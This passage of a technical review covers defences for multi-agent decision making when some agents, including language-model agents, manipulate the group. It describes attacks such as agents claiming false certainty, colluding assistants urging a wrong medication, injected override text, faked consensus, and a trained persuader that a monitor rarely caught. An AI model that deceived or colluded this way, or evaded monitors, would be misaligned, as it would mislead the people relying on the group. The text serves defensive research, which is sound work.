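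| Task | Confidence | Agents right before | Agents right after | Group decision right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Stated | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| School maths | Probed | 14.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety questions | Stated | 25.7% | 30% | 30% |
| Safety questions | Probed | 14.3% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The starting figure of 14.3% is one agent in seven, which is consistent with the strong model getting every question right and the weak ones getting every question wrong. On such questions, a probe that always scored Llama 3.1 above Llama 3 would get a perfect score. The test also had only ten questions, and a method that is right 74% of the time would get all ten right about one time in twenty. The poor result for stated confidence on safety questions may be partly due to the prompt, which asked how sure the agent was that it *should*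 answer, not how sure it was that its answer was right.

A manipulator can misstate its confidence. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* with four strong honest agents, two weak honest agents and one manipulator that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. In a fully connected group using CP-WBFT, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81% to 50% on 100 competition maths problems, and from 85% to 17% on 30 common-sense questions. The two-stage rule explains these drops, since any agent that is less than certain can end up copying the manipulator, and no other answer can have an average confidence above 1.0.

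This attack defeats stated confidence, since a manipulator can simply type "1.0", but not the hidden-level probe, which is a classifier that reads the agent's internal activity. The protection holds only if the decision maker runs the models itself or can otherwise see inside them. An outside agent that reports its own probe score can lie about it as easily as about its confidence.

The classifier used for probing learned from honest mistakes, and Zheng and colleagues did not test it on a model that knows the right answer and deliberately writes a wrong one. Such a model's internal activity might reveal the lie, or it might resemble that of a confident model. A probe also can't be expected to catch an honest agent that believes a forged document.

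### Letting someone else score the answer

Lee and colleagues' method, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what a sender claims about its answer and has each receiver judge the answer itself. Every agent first scores its own answer, then scores its neighbours' answers with the same prompt. It discards the lowest-scoring neighbours' answers, up to a fixed number, but only those that score below its own. It then reconsiders the question given the remaining answers and their scores.

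With the same kind of liar in a fully connected group, most of the damage disappeared:

| | CP-WBFT, stated confidence | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agents, maths | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Strong agents, common sense | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| Majority of honest agents right, maths | 49% | 78% |
| Majority of honest agents right, common sense | 16.7% | 83.3% |

The strong agents still ended slightly worse than they began, but the weak ones improved, from 26% to 34% on maths. The method's main benefit was limiting the harm done by the lying agent. It is limited because a weak agent has to judge other agents' answers with the same weak model that produced its own.

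Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, use one trusted judge instead, and remember its verdicts. Every agent starts with a credibility score of, for example, 0.5. After each question the team receives a reward between −1 for a misleading answer and +1 for a good one, and each agent's score changes according to its share in the result:

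new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward),

where η sets the speed of learning. A coordinator then gives more weight to agents with higher scores.

The contribution can be a Shapley value, a concept from game theory. It is the average change in the team's reward when the agent's answer joins each possible subset of the others' answers. This becomes impractical when agents talk to each other, because every subset would need its own discussion. In that case a language-model judge reads the discussion and estimates how much each agent influenced the final answer. (Taken literally, the formula misfires with Shapley values. An agent that drags the team down has a negative contribution, and a negative contribution times a negative reward raises its score. A judge that only measures the size of an agent's influence avoids the problem.)

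Dissenters fare better under influence scoring than under the filters in the previous section. An honest agent that the group overruled had little influence on the outcome, so its score should hardly change. For the same reason, a manipulator that persuades no one loses little of its score.

The main experiments used two honest agents and three adversaries, all small language models, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Most gains from adding credibility scores to the same coordinator were between 5 and 25 percentage points, but one comparison showed a loss of 7 points. Qwen 2.5 agents improved from 65% to 75.5% on school maths. On school maths, majority voting did better than credibility scoring even though most agents were adversaries, partly because some adversaries switched to the right answer during the discussion.

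The results depended heavily on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a much smaller model, the Qwen agents' accuracy on school maths fell by 54%. Even GPT-4o mini was unreliable at judging a set of 50 programming tasks. On those tasks, a single agent was right 32% of the time before any discussion, while the group with credibility scores was right only 12% to 16% of the time. A better judge would help, but Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that it might then be simpler to have the judge do the task itself, and the same doubt applied to the watchdog in RAPS.

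### MiniRep: current answers and past behaviour together

MiniRep is based on the idea that neither a record nor a content check is enough alone. Its *response analyser* scores every answer before the group decides. Normally, a quarter of an answer's quality score comes from its agreement with the other answers. The rest comes from a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) that Zhang and colleagues trained to estimate whether an answer is correct. A separate small network checks for signs of manipulation, such as text that tries to override instructions or falsely claims that everyone agrees.

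The analyser flags up to three out of ten answers that look both wrong and manipulative. Answers that agree closely with the rest are largely exempt. This exemption protects honest agents when the verifier is mistaken, but it would protect manipulators if they were the majority.

Next, the *aggregator* adjusts each agent's weight:

weight = historical weight × exp(3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk) × penalties.

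Suppose the honest agents in the circle example have a quality score of 0.8 and no risk, and the manipulators have a quality score of 0.2 and a risk of 0.1. The median quality is 0.8, so each manipulator's weight is multiplied by exp(−2.6), or about 0.07. Their combined weight falls from 8.83 to 0.66, and the correct answer wins easily. If the analyser also flags them, their risk rises to at least 0.9 and a penalty multiplies their weight by 0.01, leaving about a millionth of the original weight. MiniRep down-weights doubtful answers and, in effect, discards flagged ones. It also limits the combined weight of agents built on the same model and counts only seven of the ten answers.

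After the decision, the *state updater* revises the records. It moves an agent's recent quality 30% of the way towards a worse score but only 8% of the way towards a better one. A flagged agent is restricted for three tasks, and suspicion fades faster once the agent has given several good answers in a row. These rules make on-off attacks harder to sustain. However, the records contain the analyser's opinions rather than verified results, so a lasting error in the verifier also persists in the reputations.

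Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep with ten agents, three of them manipulators, and seven types of attack. In three of the attacks, the manipulators submit the same random wrong answer, the wrong answer likely to do the most damage, or different arguments for one wrong conclusion. In two more, they behave well for 30 tasks before attacking, either all together or a selected few at a time. In the last two, a manipulator takes an honest answer and changes one arithmetic operation or one boundary value.

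They combined these attacks with four mixes of models and four choices of which agents to corrupt. That gave 112 attack conditions for each of three sets of 100 tasks: competition maths (MATH), programming (HumanEval Pro) and labelling the emotions in a text (GoEmotions). They compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including majority voting and the beta model:

| Task | Best baseline, clean | MiniRep, clean | Best baseline, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
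|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| HumanEval Pro | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| GoEmotions, exact match | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| GoEmotions, partial credit | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |

Only the MATH results are informative. With 100 tasks, a score near 80% has a standard error of about four points. Averaging over the 112 conditions has limited benefit because they all reuse the same tasks. The differences between methods are more precise than the scores, since the methods worked from the same stored answers. Still, the lead of 0.23 points on HumanEval Pro under attack is a quarter of one task, and the loss of 1.75 points without an attack is less than two tasks. The differences on GoEmotions are just as small. On MATH, the lead is seven or eight tasks in a hundred. If two methods differed on 15 of the 100 tasks, the standard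 error of the difference would be just under four points, so a lead of 7.5 would be about twice the standard error, which is good but not overwhelming evidence.

On MATH, MiniRep's lead over the best baseline under attack depended heavily on the mix of models. It led by 7.1 points when all the agents were strong, by 10.8 with seven strong and three weak agents, and by 12.7 with a random mix. When all the agents were weak, it trailed by 0.3 points, presumably because there were too few good answers to select from.

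MiniRep's lead on MATH was also almost the same without manipulators (7.50 points) as with them (7.58). Under attack, majority voting lost 15.5 points and MiniRep lost 4.8, but the beta model lost only 0.9. MiniRep's advantage over its best rivals therefore seems to come mainly from picking better answers, with or without manipulators.

The detector flagged only about 35% of the manipulated MATH answers, along with 9% to 10% of the others. The verifier rated about 98% of the manipulated answers as low quality, but it gave the same rating to about 45% of the rest, some of which were honest mistakes. These rates also suggest that checking whether an answer is right contributed more than working out who is lying, but the experiments can't confirm this because Zhang and colleagues did not run MiniRep without its verifier. The baselines that keep records used the same verifier's scores, but only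 to update those records after each decision. A useful extra baseline would simply choose the answer that the verifier rates highest.

MiniRep is meant for groups that debate, but the agents in these runs each answered alone, so the manipulators had no chance to talk honest agents out of correct answers. Zhang and colleagues also did not test attackers who know the screening models and write answers to get past them. Such attackers may be hard to detect. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to mislead a group, and a language-model monitor flagged it in only 13% of debates.

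### A verifier with the last word

In medicine, the decision maker can often compare an answer with a published guideline. Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025), in *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, tested such a check against collusion. An "AI doctor" prescribes a medicine after hearing from several manipulative assistants. They all recommend the same wrong treatment and refer vaguely to safety concerns and updated protocols. In one case they urge hydroxyzine for high blood pressure, where the guideline answer is lisinopril. A verifier then compares the doctor's choice with the guideline and overrules it if the two differ.

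The main test used 50 questions and four assistants, and ran mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. A smaller trial with Grok 4 Fast showed the same pattern.

| Doctor | Wrong prescriptions |
|---|---|
| Follows the assistants automatically if more than three agree | 100% |
| Has instructions to respect the majority | 98% |
| Reasons independently | 98% |
| Has instructions to respect the majority, and a verifier | 0% |

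The figure for the independent doctor is weak evidence of the effect of collusion. Bashir and colleagues counted any departure from the expected drug, dose or frequency as a successful attack, and this doctor often named the right drug with a different dose. They report no run without manipulators, so the doctor might have failed nearly as often on its own. The smaller trial is better evidence of group pressure, because the doctor told to respect the majority resisted two assistants but gave in to four.

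The verifier scored perfectly because it had access to the expected answers. The study shows that a trusted reference with the power to overrule a panel can block its decision, even a unanimous one. It didn't measure how often a verifier would find the right guideline by itself, or notice that a patient is an exception to it.

A verifier with the last word also makes the system exactly as reliable as the verifier. The decision maker could instead count its verdict as one more vote, with a log-odds weight. Take the seven agents from the running example, two of whom always lie, and give each a weight of 1.39. They are right 73.7% of the time without a verifier. Now add a verifier that the decision maker believes to be right 90% of the time, which gives it a weight of 2.20, and suppose its errors are independent of theirs:

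| The verifier is actually | Verifier has the last word | Verifier has a weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 90% | 88.1% |
| Right 70% of the time | 70% | 75.8% |
| Always wrong, because a manipulator controls it | 0% | 32.8% |

If the verifier is as good as its rating, the weighted vote does about two percentage points worse than letting the verifier make the final decision. If a manipulator controls the verifier, the weighted vote does almost 33 points better, but still far worse than having no verifier. Letting a verifier make the final decision makes sense when it checks a source that the agents can't alter and its answers are easy to audit. A language model that reads the agents' arguments meets neither condition, since a manipulator can write those arguments to influence it.

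Disagreement between the panel and the verifier can help the decision maker choose which questions to investigate. If the verifier is right 90% of the time, the two agree on 69% of questions and are right on 96% of those, so the decision maker could act on these and investigate the rest. But if the verifier always lies, it agrees with the panel only when the panel is wrong. The decision maker would then act on wrong answers to 26% of questions and investigate every question the panel got right. A verifier therefore needs occasional tests with known answers, like any other agent.

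### Checking the support for an argument

A decision maker can check whether the evidence supports a diagnosis even when, as in most cases, there is no known correct answer to compare it with. In *MedCollab* (Zhan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a general-practitioner agent selects up to five specialists from a pool of 23. Each specialist has to connect every proposed diagnosis to findings in the patient's record and to medical knowledge, including papers from the PubMed database. A verifier scores each proposal from 0 to 1 on four criteria: support in the record, support in medical knowledge, plausibility, and freedom from contradictions. The system averages the four scores and accepts only proposals that reach 0.7.

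After each round of discussion, the system also multiplies the specialist's weight by

exp(−0.8 × (1 − average quality))

and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. If one specialist averages 0.9 and another 0.4, the second has 67% of the first one's weight after one round and 20% after four, the maximum number of rounds. Even a specialist with a score of zero keeps 4% of the weight of one with a perfect score. MedCollab therefore discards weak proposals but only down-weights the agents behind them. An honest specialist with one poorly supported idea can still contribute a good one.

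With GPT-4o as the underlying model, MedCollab named the correct main diagnosis in 76.9% of 1,500 cases from ClinicalBench and 57.7% of 983 hospital cases from MIMIC-IV. The best competing systems reached 68.7% and 55.0%, and GPT-4o alone reached 65.5% and 53.4%. The 8.2-point lead on ClinicalBench is far larger than the standard error of about one point, but the 2.7-point lead on MIMIC-IV is less certain.

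Removing the verifier-guided audit lowered accuracy on ClinicalBench from 76.9% to 49.7%, well below GPT-4o alone. Removing the step that links diagnoses into chains of causes and complications lowered it to 52.9%. Much of the audit's apparent benefit comes from repairing a process that does worse than a single model when a part is missing.

Zhan and colleagues did not test manipulators. Their check should catch a colluding assistant that appeals to unnamed "updated protocols", because such a claim cites nothing in the patient's record. It would be weaker against a manipulator that cites real findings and omits those that contradict its diagnosis. The verifier looks for contradictions, but it has to search the whole record for them, not only the passages the specialist cited.

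## Discard or down-weight: setting the threshold

Track records, trust signals and content checks can at best give the decision maker a probability that an agent is honest. They don't show what the agent will do if it is a manipulator, which also affects the value of its report. The right threshold for discarding agents therefore depends on the attack, which manipulators can choose to suit the threshold.

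### What a suspect report is worth

Suppose an agent is honest with probability h, and is right 80% of the time if it is honest. If manipulators know the truth and always report the opposite, the agent's report is right with probability 0.8h. At h = 0.625 that is exactly one half, so the report is worthless, and below 0.625 it is worth reversing. If manipulators answer at random, the report is right with probability 0.5 + 0.3h, which is above one half for any positive h. It then always keeps some positive weight. Manipulators that flip their own noisy observations fall in between, with a probability of 0.2 + 0.6h. The log-odds weights are:

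| Chance that the agent is honest | Manipulators always lie | Manipulators flip their observations | Manipulators answer at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 0.625 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | −0.41 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | −1.39 | −0.62 | 0.30 |

In the bottom row, the decision maker should either reverse the same report and count it as strongly as an honest agent's vote, or leave it unreversed and give it a small positive weight. The decision maker can't tell which without knowing the strategy.

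Discarding a suspect report is the cautious choice when a manipulator may change its strategy. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be honest or a manipulator, honest agents are right 80% of the time, and manipulators know the right answer. If manipulators always lie, the agent's report is right 40% of the time, so reversing it gives the right answer 60% of the time. But a manipulator that expects to be reversed can start telling the truth, which makes the original report right 90% of the time and the reversed one 10%. Of the three options, only discarding the report guarantees that the decision maker is no worse off than before receiving it, whatever the manipulator does.

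Discarding a report is too cautious when the agent is honest with probability above 0.625. The report is then right more than half the time even if every manipulator lies, so the decision maker can safely keep it at the weight in the "always lie" column. For an agent that is honest with probability 0.9, that weight is 0.94 instead of 1.39. If manipulators don't always lie, the decision can only improve.

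### A guarantee against any strategy

In *Provably Secure Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Information* (2024), Wang, Muller and Sun call a decision rule *ε-robust* if it is right with probability at least 1 − ε whatever the manipulators report, even when the manipulators know the rule. They assume that each source has a known probability of being honest and that honest sources are always right.

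Suppose some sources report A and the rest report B. The reports would look the same whichever group was honest, so no rule can be right in both cases. The best rule is to accept the report of the group that is more likely to be honest. Wang et al. call this the *Most Probable Realisation* rule, where a realisation is one possible set of honest sources. With three sources that are honest with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the chance that only the first is honest is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 9.6%. The chance that only the other two are honest is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 8.4%. The rule therefore accepts the first source's report when it contradicts the other two.

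If the sources' honesty is independent, no other rule has a better guarantee. For sources above one half, the rule makes the same decisions as a vote with log-odds weights calculated from h. It ignores sources below one half, whereas the log-odds formula would reverse them. In one of the paper's examples, three sources are honest with probabilities 0.65, 0.60 and 0.42. The rule ignores the third source and follows the first, so it is right at least 65% of the time. A weighted vote that reverses the third source can guarantee only 39%, the chance that the first two are both honest. When those two disagree, the third source's reversed report decides the vote. The result is then wrong whenever the third source tells the truth, which an honest source always does and a manipulator can choose to do.

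Honest agents make mistakes, and Wang and colleagues suggest treating those mistakes as additional malice. An agent that is honest with probability 0.9 and right 80% of the time when honest would count as honest with probability 0.72, which gives the same cautious weight of 0.94 as before. A majority vote among seven such agents is right at least 89.8% of the time, whatever the manipulators among them do.

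The optimality result requires independence, which fails when one attacker controls several accounts, because discovering that one account is malicious makes the others more suspect. The Most Probable Realisation rule still has a guarantee then, but not always the best one. In one of the paper's examples it guarantees 50%, while following one particular source guarantees 60%. Wang and colleagues prove that finding the best rule in this case is NP-hard, even when the probability of every possible set of honest sources is given, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. They tried several shortcuts on groups of 3 to 11 sources. The one that generally did best starts from one rule and repeatedly makes whichever change improves it most.

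When sources collude, a rule that chooses at random can also beat every fixed rule. Suppose that all 11 sources are honest with probability 12%, exactly ten with probability 55% and exactly four with probability 33%. The best fixed rule guarantees a 79% chance of choosing the correct answer. Picking at random among the answers that at least four sources support guarantees 83.5%, because when only four sources are honest, at most one false answer can also have four supporters.

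### Screening agents by a trust signal

All these rules take h as given. In *Exploiting Trust for Resilient Hypothesis Testing with Malicious Robots*, Cavorsi, Akgün and colleagues (2023) combine working out whom to trust with deciding the question. For each robot, their decision maker receives one yes-or-no report and a *trust value*, which is noisy evidence of the robot's honesty that doesn't depend on the report.

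The trust values come from Wi-Fi signals. A robot that invents extra robots sends all their messages from one place, so the signals arrive with similar fingerprints. Software compares the fingerprints and gives each sender a value between zero and one, and a sender passes at 0.5 or above. In the robot experiment, 83.5% of readings from honest robots passed, as did 16.9% of readings from malicious robots. The test detects only faked identities, so a lone malicious robot that has its own radio and invents no others would probably pass as often as an honest one.

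The *two-stage method* works as follows:

1. For each robot, divide the probability of its trust value if it is honest by the probability if it is malicious. A pass gives 0.835 / 0.169 = 4.9, and a fail gives 0.165 / 0.831 = 0.2.
2. Discard every robot whose ratio is below a threshold. If the ratio equals the threshold, keep the robot with some fixed probability.
3. Combine the remaining reports with the Chair-Varshney rule, as if all of them were honest.

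To set the threshold, the decision maker needs an upper limit on the share of malicious robots. It calculates the error for each possible threshold under the worst attack and picks the threshold with the smallest error. Cavorsi et al. prove that in the worst attack, as many robots as the limit allows are malicious and all of them always send false reports. Constant lying doesn't make these robots easier to detect, because the screening is based on their radio signals, not their reports. Since the worst attack is known, the method doesn't need an estimate of the malicious robots' strategy.

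They also show that if honest robots are much more likely than malicious ones to pass, the error falls at least exponentially as the number of robots grows.

### What screening costs when nobody is lying

In the seven-agent example, suppose the decision maker discards every agent that fails the wireless test, takes a plain majority of the rest, and breaks ties with a coin toss. If two agents always lie, accuracy rises from 73.7% to 87.3%. If none do, accuracy falls from 96.7% to 94.5%, because the test removes 16.5% of honest agents.

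Screening therefore gains 13.6 percentage points in one case and loses 2.2 in the other. If q is the probability of the two-liar attack, and the only alternative is no attack, screening pays when

13.6q > 2.2(1 − q),

which is when q is above about 14%. The two-stage method never makes this comparison. Given a limit of two manipulators, it assumes that both are present and lying, so it would screen the agents even if an attack were very unlikely.

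Down-weighting is a third option. Suppose the decision maker counts the vote of an agent that fails the test as half a vote:

| Treatment of agents that fail | Right with no liars | Right with two liars | Best when the chance of attack is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vote | 96.7% | 73.7% | below 6% |
| Half a vote | 96.3% | 80.3% | between 6% and 21% |
| Discard | 94.5% | 87.3% | above 21% |

Giving a suspect report half a vote does almost no harm when everyone is honest, and under attack it provides about half the benefit of discarding the report. At the break-even point of 14%, where keeping and discarding do equally well, half a vote does better than either by only half a percentage point. A decision maker unsure whether attacks are rare or common therefore loses little by fully keeping or discarding the report instead.

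The mixture calculation leads to a similar conclusion, that a failed test can justify discarding an agent when dishonest agents are common but only down-weighting it when they are rare. If each agent is honest with probability 5/7, one that passes the test is honest with probability 92.5% and one that fails with probability 33.2%. Because 33.2% is far below the 0.625 threshold, the cautious choice is to discard the agent that fails. If the prior probability of honesty is above 89.4%, even an agent that fails stays above 0.625, and the decision maker should only down-weight it.

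Improving the signal helps more than improving the threshold. Suppose the decision maker takes five readings from each agent, with independent errors, and requires at least three to pass. Honest agents then pass 96.5% of the time and liars 3.7%. Accuracy is 96.1% with no liars and 92.7% with two, and screening is worthwhile once the chance of attack exceeds about 3%. The true gain is smaller because real readings from one radio will not be fully independent. Hallyburton and Pajic report that their trust-based fusion did not harm the result in runs without an attack. Repeated evidence may explain this, since their system updates its trust at every frame.

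### When to ignore every report

Screening fails if there are too many manipulators, because even a small share of them passing the test can outnumber the honest agents who pass. Let m be the share of manipulators among N agents. On average, 0.835(1 − m)N honest agents and 0.169mN manipulators pass. If honest agents never make mistakes, the two groups are equal when

m = 0.835 / (0.835 + 0.169) = 83%.

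Beyond this critical share, the agents that pass are wrong more often than right, and the decision maker should ignore all of them and rely on the prior. (Equation 58 in Cavorsi and colleagues' paper has the honest pass rate twice in the denominator, which would make the critical share 50% for every signal. The mean given just before their equation 56 leads to the formula above.)

The figure of 83% is too optimistic for agents that are right only 80% of the time. Each honest agent that passes adds 0.8 correct votes and 0.2 wrong ones on average, a net 0.6. The critical share is then

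m = 0.6 × 0.835 / (0.6 × 0.835 + 0.169) = 75%.

At this point, an agent that passes the test is also honest with probability exactly 0.625. Without any signal, the critical share of liars is 37.5%, so the wireless test doubles the share that a large group can tolerate. Kallas puts the share of attackers that blinds a decision maker who has no outside evidence at 50%, even if the attackers know the truth. The mixture calculation confirms 50% for attackers that flip their own observations, but attackers who know the truth need only 37.5% when honest agents are right 80% of the time.

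In a group of seven, the change comes between five and six liars:

| Liars among the seven | All votes count | Agents that fail discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 90.1% | 91.5% |
| 2 | 73.7% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 80.8% |
| 4 | 0% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 0% | 57.4% |
| 6 | 0% | 38.1% |

If both answers are equally likely beforehand, tossing a coin is better than following the screened majority once six agents are lying. An uneven prior makes the fallback attractive much earlier. If only one machine in five is faulty, always answering "not faulty" is right 80% of the time, which beats the screened majority from four liars upwards and nearly matches it at three. (The two-stage method would add the prior to the vote, where it would count as much as one honest agent.)

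The two-stage method falls back on the prior automatically. If every threshold that lets robots through has a worst-case error at least as high as the probability of the less likely answer, the method chooses a threshold that no robot can pass. In a simulation with ten robots, an even prior and a slightly different signal, it began ignoring every report when about 80% of the robots were malicious. The same calculation with that simulation's error and pass rates gives 74%. This is consistent with the simulation result, because with ten robots the malicious share can only change in steps of 10%.

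### Estimating honesty and the answer together

The two-stage method ignores what the reports reveal about the robots, and it needs a limit on the number of malicious robots. Cavorsi and colleagues' second method, the *Adversarial Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test*, estimates the robots' honesty, the attack strategy and the answer together. For each of the two possible answers, it finds the list of malicious robots, and the single rate at which they report wrongly, that best explain the trust values and reports. It then compares how probable the two best explanations make that evidence, taking the prior odds into account.

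With 11 robots there are 2,048 possible lists of which robots are malicious, and the number doubles with each extra robot. The search stays manageable because the best-fitting error rate must equal the number of wrong reports from malicious robots divided by the number of malicious robots, and with 11 robots this fraction can take only 43 values. Once the rate is fixed, the method can label each robot separately by comparing how probable its trust value and report are for an honest robot and for a malicious one. A robot that fails the wireless test can still be labeled honest if its report doesn't fit the attack.

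Because the method fits the attack rate separately for each answer, agreement among suspects gives it almost no evidence. Suppose two of the seven agents pass the test and contradict each other, while the other five fail and all report a fault. A decision maker convinced that manipulators always lie would take the five reports as strong evidence against a fault. Under the joint method, two explanations are almost equally good, with odds of 1.01 to 1: the five are manipulators lying about a sound machine, or manipulators telling the truth about a faulty one. In cases like this, the method effectively discards the suspects, as the cautious rule would.

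Cavorsi and colleagues tested both methods on a model road network with 11 robots: five honest, three malicious, and three fake ones that the malicious robots had invented. The robots drove between two points about 4.5 metres apart and reported whether their stretch of road was congested, which meant that at least two robots were on it. Honest robots had noisy position data, with a false-alarm rate of 8% and a missed-detection rate of 21%. The malicious robots knew the truth and reported the opposite 99% of the time. In 15 minutes, the decision maker made 61,233 decisions:

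| Method | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Knows which robots are malicious and discards them | 19.5% |
| Joint method | 29.0% |
| Two-stage method | 30.5% |
| Always answers "no congestion" | 35.7% |
| Discards robots that disagreed with most of the last five decisions | 49.1% |
| Same, looking at one decision | 50.8% |
| Trusts every robot | 52.0% |

Methods that judged robots by their agreement with the group's decision did little better than trusting everyone, because most of the robots were malicious. The two methods that used the wireless signal did much better. The fairest comparison, though, is with ignoring the robots. The road was clear in 64.3% of cases, so always guessing that it was clear would have been wrong 35.7% of the time. The two-stage method's error rate was about 5 percentage points lower than that, and the joint method's was about 7 points lower.

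Part of the remaining error was unavoidable because every robot on the stretch of road was malicious in 28.1% of the tests. In those tests, even a decision maker that knew this could only rely on the prior. If congestion was as common in those tests as in the others, they account for about half of the 19.5% error in the top row.

The difference of 1.5 points between the two methods is weak evidence that the joint method is better, because the decision maker ran 30 tests a second on each occupied stretch of road, and thousands of consecutive tests involved the same robots in nearly the same positions. The joint method also did better in Cavorsi and colleagues' simulations, though it needed more computation. The researchers gave both methods accurate figures for the robots' error rates and the wireless signal, which they had measured in advance by comparing the system's behaviour with the truth.

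Cavorsi and colleagues assume that manipulators act independently, although in their own experiment half of the malicious identities were invented by the other half. Coordinated reports do no extra harm to the two-stage method, because its threshold already allows for every manipulator being wrong at once. Trust signals that pass or fail together can do harm, though with two liars among seven agents they would lower accuracy only from 87.3% to 86.5%. But if most of a large group were malicious and all the manipulators passed together 16.9% of the time, the error could never fall below 16.9%, however many robots joined. The joint method is more vulnerable to coordination, because it also assumes that every manipulator lies at the same rate.

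*Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (2025) relaxes the assumption for a related problem, in which agents must agree without a central decision maker. It allows malicious agents to coordinate and vary how often they attack, provided that their average trust value always stays below a fixed limit.

### When suspicion comes from the reports themselves

Many systems have no physical signal, so they must base the threshold on each agent's past agreement with the group, as the reputation baseline in the robot experiment did. This works well when manipulators are a clear minority. According to Kallas, one such scheme with majority voting isolated more than 95% of attackers and almost no honest nodes, as long as attackers made up less than 40% of the network.

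A threshold on the reports gives manipulators a reason to lie less. Kallas describes an on-off attacker that estimates how suspicious it looks and times its lies to stay under the threshold. The proposed defence gives an agent a point each time it crosses the threshold and excludes it permanently after enough points. This defence worked well against up to three attackers, but it can also permanently exclude an honest sensor that has a temporary fault.

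*A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015) uses no threshold. The decision maker evaluates how well each possible sequence of answers explains all the reports, allowing for the chance that each agent is honest or malicious. Suppose an agent agrees with a proposed sequence of four answers only once. An honest agent would produce that particular pattern of one match and three misses with probability 0.8 × 0.2³ = 0.0064, while a manipulator that always flips its observations would produce it with probability 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.1024. If two agents in seven are malicious, this one has a 13.5% probability of being honest under that sequence, and the decision maker weights its reports accordingly. It never excludes an agent, so it also uses the information in a liar's reports.

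This is the most accurate rule possible if the decision maker knows how manipulators are distributed among the agents and how often they flip their reports. It usually doesn't know the flipping rate, so Abrardo and his co-authors treat the choice of rate as a game. The decision maker guesses a rate and builds its rule on the guess, while the manipulators pick the real rate without knowing the guess. In simulations, the resulting decisions were more accurate than those of two earlier methods that isolate suspects.

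The manipulators' best strategy also changed. They did best against the isolation methods by flipping every report, but against the optimal rule they sometimes did better by making their reports uninformative, especially when the decision maker had a long series of reports and good information about how many manipulators to expect. *A Message Passing Approach for Decision Fusion in Adversarial Multi-Sensor Networks* (2017) explains that constant flipping makes malicious nodes easier to isolate. In some of the games that Kallas analyses, such as one with exactly eight manipulators among 20 nodes, no pair of fixed rates was stable because one side could always gain by changing its own, so both had to choose at random.

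## Rules that need no list of suspects

A decision maker with no track records, no trust signal and no way to check the answers may still know the maximum number of agents that could be manipulating. For example, it may know that an attacker could afford to bribe at most two of seven agents. Some rules then protect the decision without identifying the manipulators.

### The median and the truncated mean

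The *truncated mean* drops the k highest and the k lowest reports and averages the rest, where k is the largest number of manipulators the decision maker expects. The *median* keeps only the middle report.

Suppose five honest agents put the probability of a fault at 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.85, and two manipulators can report whatever they like:

| | Both manipulators report 0 | Both report 1 |
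|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Truncated mean (k = 2) | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.80 |

A report survives truncation only if at least k others are as high or higher and at least k are as low or lower. Since there are at most k manipulators, at least one honest report is at least as high as the survivor, and at least one is at least as low. The result therefore lies within the range of the honest reports, though manipulators can still move it within that range.

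A truncated mean can be applied to yes-or-no reports by counting "faulty" as one and "not faulty" as zero. With seven agents and two reports dropped at each end, four "faulty" votes leave two ones and a zero, so the truncated mean is 2/3. Five "faulty" votes leave only ones, so the mean is 1. In general, if x of n agents vote "faulty" and k reports are dropped at each end, the truncated mean is (x − k)/(n − 2k), capped at zero and one. Like discarding dissenters, truncation never changes which answer has the majority, so the seven agents with two liars are still right 73.7% of the time.

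### When the truncated mean is the best rule

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) examines whether any rule does better. It assumes that the honest experts are equally accurate and give yes-or-no reports, and that the share of manipulators is bounded. The manipulators know the truth, see the honest reports and can collude. The honest experts' errors may be correlated in any way, and the decision maker doesn't know how.

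A rule's *regret* is its expected loss minus that of an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest reports and knows how their errors are related. The best rule is the one with the smallest worst-case regret. Under absolute loss (the distance between the forecast and the truth), that rule is the truncated mean.

The seven agents show why correlation matters. Suppose that all five honest agents are right half the time, and exactly three of them are right the other half. Each is still right 80% of the time. This pattern is the worst case for all four rules in the table, which gives their expected absolute error with two liars:

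| Reports dropped at each end | Honest errors independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.331 | 0.333 |
| 3 (median, or majority vote) | 0.263 | 0.500 |

If honest errors are independent, majority voting is better than the truncated mean. The truncated mean is for a decision maker who can't rule out shared errors. (The paper's formula for a wrong guess of k has two terms the wrong way round, which would give the plain mean a negative regret. Corrected, it gives the worst cases in the first three rows, but it doesn't hold when the guess is too high, as in the last row.)

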